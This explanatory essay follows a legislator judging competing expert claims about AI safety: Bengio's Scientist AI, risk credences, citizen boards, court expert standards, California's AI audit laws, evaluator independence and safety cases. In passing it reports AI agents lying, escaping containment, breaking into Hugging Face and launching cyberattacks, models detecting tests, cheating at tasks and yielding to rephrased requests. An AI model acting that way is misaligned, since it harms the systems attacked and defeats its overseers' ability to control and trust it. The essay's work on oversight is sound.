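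Hinton suggested at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that developers give AI systems something like maternal instincts. The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He thought a system that cared about people as a mother cares about her child would not want to lose that instinct, even if it could change itself. He admitted he did not know how to build such a system. No one has shown how to tell a system that cares about people from one that has learned to behave as if it did.

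The legislator cannot average the three ideas, because Bengio wants a system with no goals, LeCun wants one with goals that engineers have fixed, and Hinton wants one devoted to people. She cannot choose by prestige either, because the answer depends on which honour she counts. Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024, Bengio is the most cited scientist alive according to CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, and all three share the Turing Award. The Turing committee judged their work on neural networks, not these proposals. Each man would have his prizes whether his safety idea was right or wrong, so the prizes are almost no evidence for it (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

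### What is attractive, and what is evidence

Scientist AI is appealing because it is meant to deliver cures and discoveries without the danger, and because its name suggests an honest researcher with no stake in the result. Bengio has said that the system has a sense of humility because it gives probabilities instead of definite answers, but those probabilities could still be badly calibrated.

The public descriptions make stronger claims than the paper does. The title of LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), states as fact what the paper argues for under assumptions, although the release's text does mention conditions. Be Giant says that in 2027 Canada will show the world that trustworthy AI is possible. Both texts would have been just as attractive if C had turned out to be enormous.

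In an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), Bengio admits that he used to play down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved. The admission suggests that he is sincere, but it also shows that he once believed what suited him about AI risk, and he now has a motive to believe that his own solution works.

Infobae's Spanish-language article *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio is now very convinced that people can build AI without hidden goals, because of a line of work rather than a single discovery. HotNews.ro's Romanian article *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume afirmă că a devenit mult mai încrezător* reports that his optimism has risen by a large margin. Both articles draw on the same interview with *Fortune*, so they give the legislator one piece of testimony,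 from the person with the most to gain if it is true.

In a September 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio discusses recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment and launched cyberattacks. The incidents support his view that agents are dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence that Scientist AI is safe.

Some of the design's appeal does count as evidence. The design avoids rewarding the system for the effects of its answers, a known problem because it gives the system a reason to manipulate people. Bengio and his co-authors have also stated their assumptions clearly enough for others to challenge them. The organisers of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, invited Bengio to give a talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, which suggests that other specialists think the idea is worth hearing.

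### A range of credences

The legislator can now use the formula that allows for an unsound argument to estimate the risk that the claim about hidden goals is false. The table shows three readers whose positions she might find defensible. All the numbers are illustrative. Each reader puts the risk at 0.1% if all six assumptions hold, but this is a guess because nobody knows C × R.

| Reader | Each assumption holds, given the earlier ones | All six hold | Risk if they do not all hold | Overall risk |
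|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 75% | 18% | 20% | 16% |
| Middle | 90% | 53% | 5% | 2.4% |
| Favourable | 97% | 83% | 1% | 0.25% |

She could therefore be anywhere from 84% to 99.75% confident that the claim is true. The doubtful reader's estimate of the risk is more than sixty times the favourable reader's. None of these figures is the risk of the whole hospital system. If honest mistakes alone carried a 3% risk of a deadly shortage, even the favourable reader would have to put the total risk at about 3%.

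Published results could narrow the range. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors from different random starting points and having people search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. If they found many dangerous ones, the middle reader might lower her confidence in the third assumption from 90% to 20%. The discovery would also be direct evidence of danger, so she might raise her estimate of the risk if the argument fails, from 5% to 20%. Her overall risk estimate would then rise from 2.4% to about 18%.

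Favorable results would change her estimate less. If the searchers found no dangerous predictors and she raised the third and fourth assumptions to 95% each, her estimate of the overall risk would fall only to 2.1%. The authors say that such tests can refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare but cannot establish it. She could lower her estimate further if a team with no ties to LawZero trained a large version and failed to find a hidden goal in it, since that would also be a reason to reduce the 5%.

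Other results would help show whether the guardrail works in a hospital. A security team could try to get 1,000 harmful orders past it, then report how many it let through and how many harmless orders it blocked. LawZero could publish the system's forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, so that pharmacists could count how often shortages it had given a 4% chance occurred. If LawZero has no working product to show by the end of 2027, the legislator will have learned little about whether the design is safe, but she will have reason to doubt that it will be ready in time to check orders.

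## Who is given the authority to judge

The doubtful reader of Bengio's argument put the risk at 16%, and the favourable reader put it at 0.25%. Even if the legislator's committee agreed on a figure, it would still have to decide whether patients should bear that risk. Being competent to estimate a risk is different from having a recognised right to accept it on other people's behalf. A surgeon usually knows better than her patient how likely an operation is to kill him, but the patient decides whether to have it.

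### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Suppose everyone agreed that the hospital system would save 2,000 lives a year but carry a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a shortage that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives a year, so anyone who judges by expected deaths would accept the system. Someone else might refuse because she thinks losing 100,000 people at once would damage the country in a way scattered deaths do not. Neither has misunderstood the system. Training in machine learning does not teach anyone how to compare the two outcomes, so a specialist has no special authority on this question.

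Some apparent public ignorance about risk is a difference in what people count as risky. The psychologist Paul Slovic reported in 1987 that students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while risk specialists ranked it 20th. The specialists' rankings mostly followed the number of deaths per year. The other groups also cared whether people had chosen the risk and whether it could kill many at once.

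The usual reply is that people cannot weigh a risk they misunderstand. In a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Those answers are hard to defend as a matter of values. Similarly, a voter who believes that an AI system can only answer questions has not really accepted the risk of one that can place orders.

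This reply shows that the people who decide need good information, but not that specialists should decide for them. A surgeon whose patient misunderstands an operation has to explain it again, not make the decision for the patient. A legislator's position differs from the patient's, though, because her specialists contradict each other and she is consenting on behalf of people who might have refused.

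Estimating a risk and accepting it are also hard to separate completely. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements whenever they decide that the evidence is strong enough, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 simulated shortages without a failure. That result is still consistent with a true failure rate of about 0.3%. If the tester reports that the system passed, he has decided that 0.3% is low enough. The legislator should ask him for the figure and make that decision herself.

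### The citizens' board in Cambridge

Cambridge, Massachusetts, once had non-specialists judge a disputed new technology. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory there for moderately hazardous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some biologists feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease, while others thought the danger was very small. After the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called two crowded hearings, the city council asked for a pause in the work, and the city manager appointed eight residents as the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

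A former mayor who sold heating oil chaired the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The other members included a physician, a nun with nursing experience, a structural engineer, a community activist and Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts academic who later wrote a history of the controversy. None of them did research on recombinant DNA. They met for about four months, heard scientists on both sides, visited laboratories, and held a mock trial in which the scientists could question each other.

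In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the federal safety guidelines, with extra conditions, such as requiring laboratories to test their bacteria for antibiotic resistance and check whether the organisms were surviving in workers' intestines. The council passed an ordinance based on these recommendations the next month. The board also held that scientists should not settle such questions among themselves, and that the public should face the risks of research only if informed citizens are willing to accept them.

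The epidemic that some people feared never came, but this is weak evidence that the board judged well, since the outcome would have been the same if it had approved the work by coin toss. The board's procedure is better evidence, because its members learned enough to add specific precautions and did so while the work was on hold, without deadline pressure.

The legislator could appoint a similar board that includes a nurse, a warehouse manager and an accident investigator. Its task would be harder than the Cambridge board's, which could start from detailed federal guidelines and consider experiments that biologists already knew how to do. An AI developer might also replace its system with a new version before a board finished four months of hearings.

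### Judges who must rule on science

Courts routinely have to decide whose judgment to rely on. In 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a trial judge's refusal to let James Frye, a murder defendant, call an expert on an early lie detector that relied on blood pressure. The court reasoned that the method had not gained general acceptance in its field. Under the Frye test, judges don't have to assess the science themselves, but they do have to choose which field's acceptance counts. If they choose lie-detector operators, the method might pass because its own practitioners accept it, as phrenologists once accepted phrenology.

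The Supreme Court replaced the test for federal courts in 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Judges now had to consider for themselves whether an expert's method was reliable. They could ask whether anyone had tested it, whether other scientists had reviewed it, how often it gave wrong answers, and whether the field accepted it. Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected that the rules did not authorise judges to become amateur scientists. A study published in 2001 gave his worry some support. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges and found that only about one in twenty clearly understood what it means for a claim to be falsifiable.

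The Supreme Court sent the case back to an appeals court, whose judges complained that they now had to resolve disputes between well-qualified scientists. They relied heavily on whether the experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit, a fact the judges could check. The families' experts had not, and the families lost. The legislator could likewise ask whether the designers ran their tests before or after they needed a permit.

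The Frye test might exclude both groups of witnesses in the case of the hospital system, since the field accepts neither view. Under the Daubert questions, a court would admit evidence about how often the present system makes mistakes, but nobody knows the error rate of a method for predicting catastrophes. A court that excludes an expert can still reach a verdict, because one side has the burden of proof. A legislator also has to decide who bears that burden, and that is partly a choice about which mistake would be worse.

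No court evaluated the scientific dispute over whether the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth. A federal judge in Hawaii dismissed a suit against the collider in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction. In *The Black Hole Case*, Eric Johnson proposed how a judge could have evaluated the safety argument without deciding who was right about the physics. The judge could ask whether the theory behind the argument might be defective, and whether the scientists had done careless work, been too credulous, neglected some dangers, or been influenced by bias.

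A judge could answer some of Johnson's questions from documents, which would show her that the physicists had replaced one argument with another and that most of the final review's authors worked for the laboratory. Judging whether a theory is defective takes more expertise, and Levy's objection to Goldman's criteria applies here too. Johnson's questions also do not settle how dangerous the machine is if the safety argument is unsound.

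### How the law chooses AI evaluators

Governments have begun to decide who may check AI developers' claims. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on the subject. Under one of them, SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations". The agency must set criteria for choosing them by 2028. It must consider whether a candidate can assess the risks of an AI system and explain its methods, employs people with "sufficient technical expertise", manages its conflicts of interest, and is not controlled by the company it assesses.

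The second law, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits compliance with California's AI rules to register with the state from 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an audit team must collectively have the skills the audit needs. Auditors may not assess their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but that rule was dropped. Each audit report must describe what the auditors could not examine, which helps readers who would otherwise assume that the audit found no problems there.

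Neither law requires candidates to show that they can find faults, for example by testing them on planted flaws as the legislator's committee might. Officials will have to decide what counts as "sufficient" expertise, so they face Socrates' problem of recognising a skill they lack. Under SB 813 they must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers have knowledge the officials need, but some work for companies whose systems the verifiers will assess.

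SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verifier, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary. Designation and registration do not count as state endorsement of an AI system or an auditor. A citizen who sees a registration number on an advertisement can conclude little more than that the auditor has registered.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of up to 60 people for their current expertise and their independence from AI developers. The panel can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous general-purpose model, but the Commission keeps the authority to act. It can then investigate the model and appoint outside experts to help. However, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that the Act only recommends that large developers hire outside evaluators.

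### What California's experts recommended

Newsom also asked for advice on what the state should do next. A state agency consulted four outside experts and published the resulting report in November 2026. The report's proposals would make the system compulsory. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main ones. The state would set minimum standards, independent bodies would test systems throughout training and use, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

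The experts were three professors of technology governance and a former technology executive. They were a reasonable choice for advice on organising oversight, but would be a poor one for deciding whether a particular model is safe. One of them, Gillian Hadfield, had proposed a similar system of licensed private regulators with Jack Clark of Anthropic in 2023. Her support for the general idea was therefore predictable, and on Barnett's test it adds little to what she had already said.

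According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report also recommends licensing auditors, revoking the licences of those who lack expertise or independence, and considering whether officials should assign auditors to companies. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that verifiers would have to give regulators their unredacted findings. These proposals are not binding until the legislature passes them.

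### Who pays the auditor

SB 813 lets verifiers take money from the companies they assess, at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that private verifiers can fail in the same way credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid the agencies to rate the bundles. If an analyst refused to give a bundle the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient agency. The agencies had government approval, but they would have lost business immediately by being strict and would not have been penalized for leniency until years later.

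The rule on payment does not stop a company from shopping around in this way. Suppose each auditor is honest but has a 10% chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe system. If a company can privately try three auditors who make mistakes independently and publish the best result, its chance of getting a pass rises to 27%. With ten auditors, it rises to 65%.

If an official assigned the auditor, the chance would go back to 10%. Scholl accepts that random assignment would deal with shopping, but says it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve. That seems too pessimistic, because the state could plant known faults in test systems and assign more work to the auditors who found the most. Auditors would then compete to find faults rather than to please clients.

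Supporters of independent verification think it is better than leaving developers to check themselves. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, shares some of Scholl's worry, and told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight evaluators might start "rubber-stamping" to keep AI companies' business. He also hopes verifiers could keep technical facts separate from political choices. Scholl calls this fanciful, because the evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics. Scholl is right that good evidence does not end political fights, but legislators can still use a reliable measurement while they argue about what to do.

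The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) gives another reason for dividing the work. AI companies have much of the relevant expertise, so California's earlier transparency law lets them design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. If outsiders had to design every precaution, they might choose ineffective ones because the field changes so quickly.

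Evaluators can also depend on developers for things other than fees. The non-profit METR says it takes no payment from AI companies. But it acknowledges that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them, and one of its staff told a California Senate hearing about "soft pressure" to do so. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, in July 2026. The credits paid for work by a model from the same family as the agents that broke in.

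Evaluators disagree with companies about who should control publication. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging developers to use evaluators with full editorial control, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. No common rules govern what a report may leave out, and neither California law requires auditors to publish their findings. A reader often has no way to find out whether a company has altered a report, though this does not show that any company has.

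An investor writing in the Financial Express proposes a compromise in which companies could correct factual errors and point out details that would help an attacker, but an independent reviewer would decide what to withhold. The public version would record that something had been left out. The legislator could at least ask each evaluator who had final approval of the report.

### Whether the companies kept their pledges

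In September 2026, after a series of incidents like the one at Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Six large technology companies later signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

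Anthropic's first embedded evaluators came from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for their work, though it says governments or a shared fund should eventually provide the money. Accenture has a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company mentioned this potential conflict of interest in its announcement.

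On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations to examine its models and safety measures. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Depending on the task, the organisations can see source code, training data and unfinished models.

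This is more access than evaluators usually had before, but less than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Both companies have started to carry out their pledges, but OpenAI has not yet kept the promise as Altman worded it.

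The evaluators are also small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, although it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. More money will not help much if developers give evaluators too little time. SecureBio, which tests what models know about biology, agreed to a five-day evaluation of OpenAI's Astra model and got four working days. Several evaluators have adopted a standard that describes 20 working days as often necessary.

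### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, so a dispute at OpenAI worried many of them. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of the three had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

In posts quoted by The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, without giving details, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, so talking to it was his job. He believed the real reason was his warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property.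 The three researchers warned that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders.

OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the three fired researchers had described. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' public letter.

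An outsider cannot tell from this who is right. A company might keep its reasons for the dismissals private to protect the people concerned, but it would have even more cause to do so if the reasons were bad. The former employees also have an interest in being believed. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary critical of the company, thezvi says that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's past conduct. The legislator can learn something about OpenAI's reputation from that, but it adds no evidence about what happened.

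Balesni and Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI hired METR as an assessor the following month, so that prediction was wrong, at least in its simplest form. The dismissals may still make employees less candid, even if OpenAI acted properly. If employees do not know which conversation led to their colleagues' dismissal, they may avoid all such conversations. California's report recommends extending the legal protection of AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees, which could make it safer to speak.

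### What the tests can show

A well-paid, independent evaluator would still have to use immature methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that results become less accurate as testers move from single models to systems of several agents. Models are also getting better at detecting when they are being tested.

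The companies acknowledge part of the problem. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argues that single-question tests may not reveal how a model behaves in longer conversations. A model might refuse a harmful request at first but comply after a user rephrases it several times.

Tests can still provide useful evidence. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat at a task, they don't do it to serve some long-term goal beyond the task. A good evaluator could report how often the hospital system exceeds its permissions in certain simulated shortages, but the legislator should be suspicious of an evaluator who claims to know how it will behave in every real shortage.

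### Safety cases

A pile of test results does not explain why anybody should think a system is safe. A safety case is meant to do that. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, and some AI researchers want developers to do the same. For a non-specialist, the main benefit is that a safety case states the assumptions next to the claims that depend on them. Part of one for the hospital system might look like this:

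| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The system seldom places a harmful order in a shortage | 2 harmful orders in 10,000 simulated shortages | The simulations resemble real shortages |
| Staff stop harmful orders in time | Staff caught 48 of 50 planted orders in a drill | Staff are as alert on an ordinary night as in a drill |
| Few patients die if staff miss one | Hospitals hold three days' supply | The stock records are right, and the roads stay open |

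The legislator can question everything in the third column without knowing any computer science. She can also combine the first two rows. If the two kinds of failure are independent, a harmful order gets past the staff in 8 of every million shortages (0.0002 × 0.04). In a country with 5,000 shortages a year, the annual chance of at least one such order would be about 4%. The failures may well not be independent, because the system is most likely to go wrong in an unusual crisis, when the staff are busiest. In that case the risk is higher.

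Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) sorted the arguments an AI safety case might use into four kinds. A developer can argue that its system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The legislator should find out which kind she is reading, since an argument from inability can fail once the developer makes the system more capable.

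But a safety case can also give people false confidence. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of a type that had been flying for more than 30 years, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence that covered the risk of fire in that part of the aircraft but badly underestimated it.

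Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Nearly everyone involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave officials the impression that it had finished. The officials did not read the reports closely enough to notice. Another company, QinetiQ, was supposed to provide independent advice but raised no effective objection.

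A reader with no training in aircraft could have counted the open hazards. For the same reason, the legislator might start reading the designers' safety case at the list of problems they have not solved. Haddon-Cave wanted such documents to be short and easy to understand, and proposed calling them "risk cases" to discourage writers from assuming the conclusion. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson later suggested that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe, because people who set out to prove it safe tend to find the evidence they are looking for. The legislator's committee could pay some of the critics to write the case that the design is unsafe, and print it beside the designers' case.
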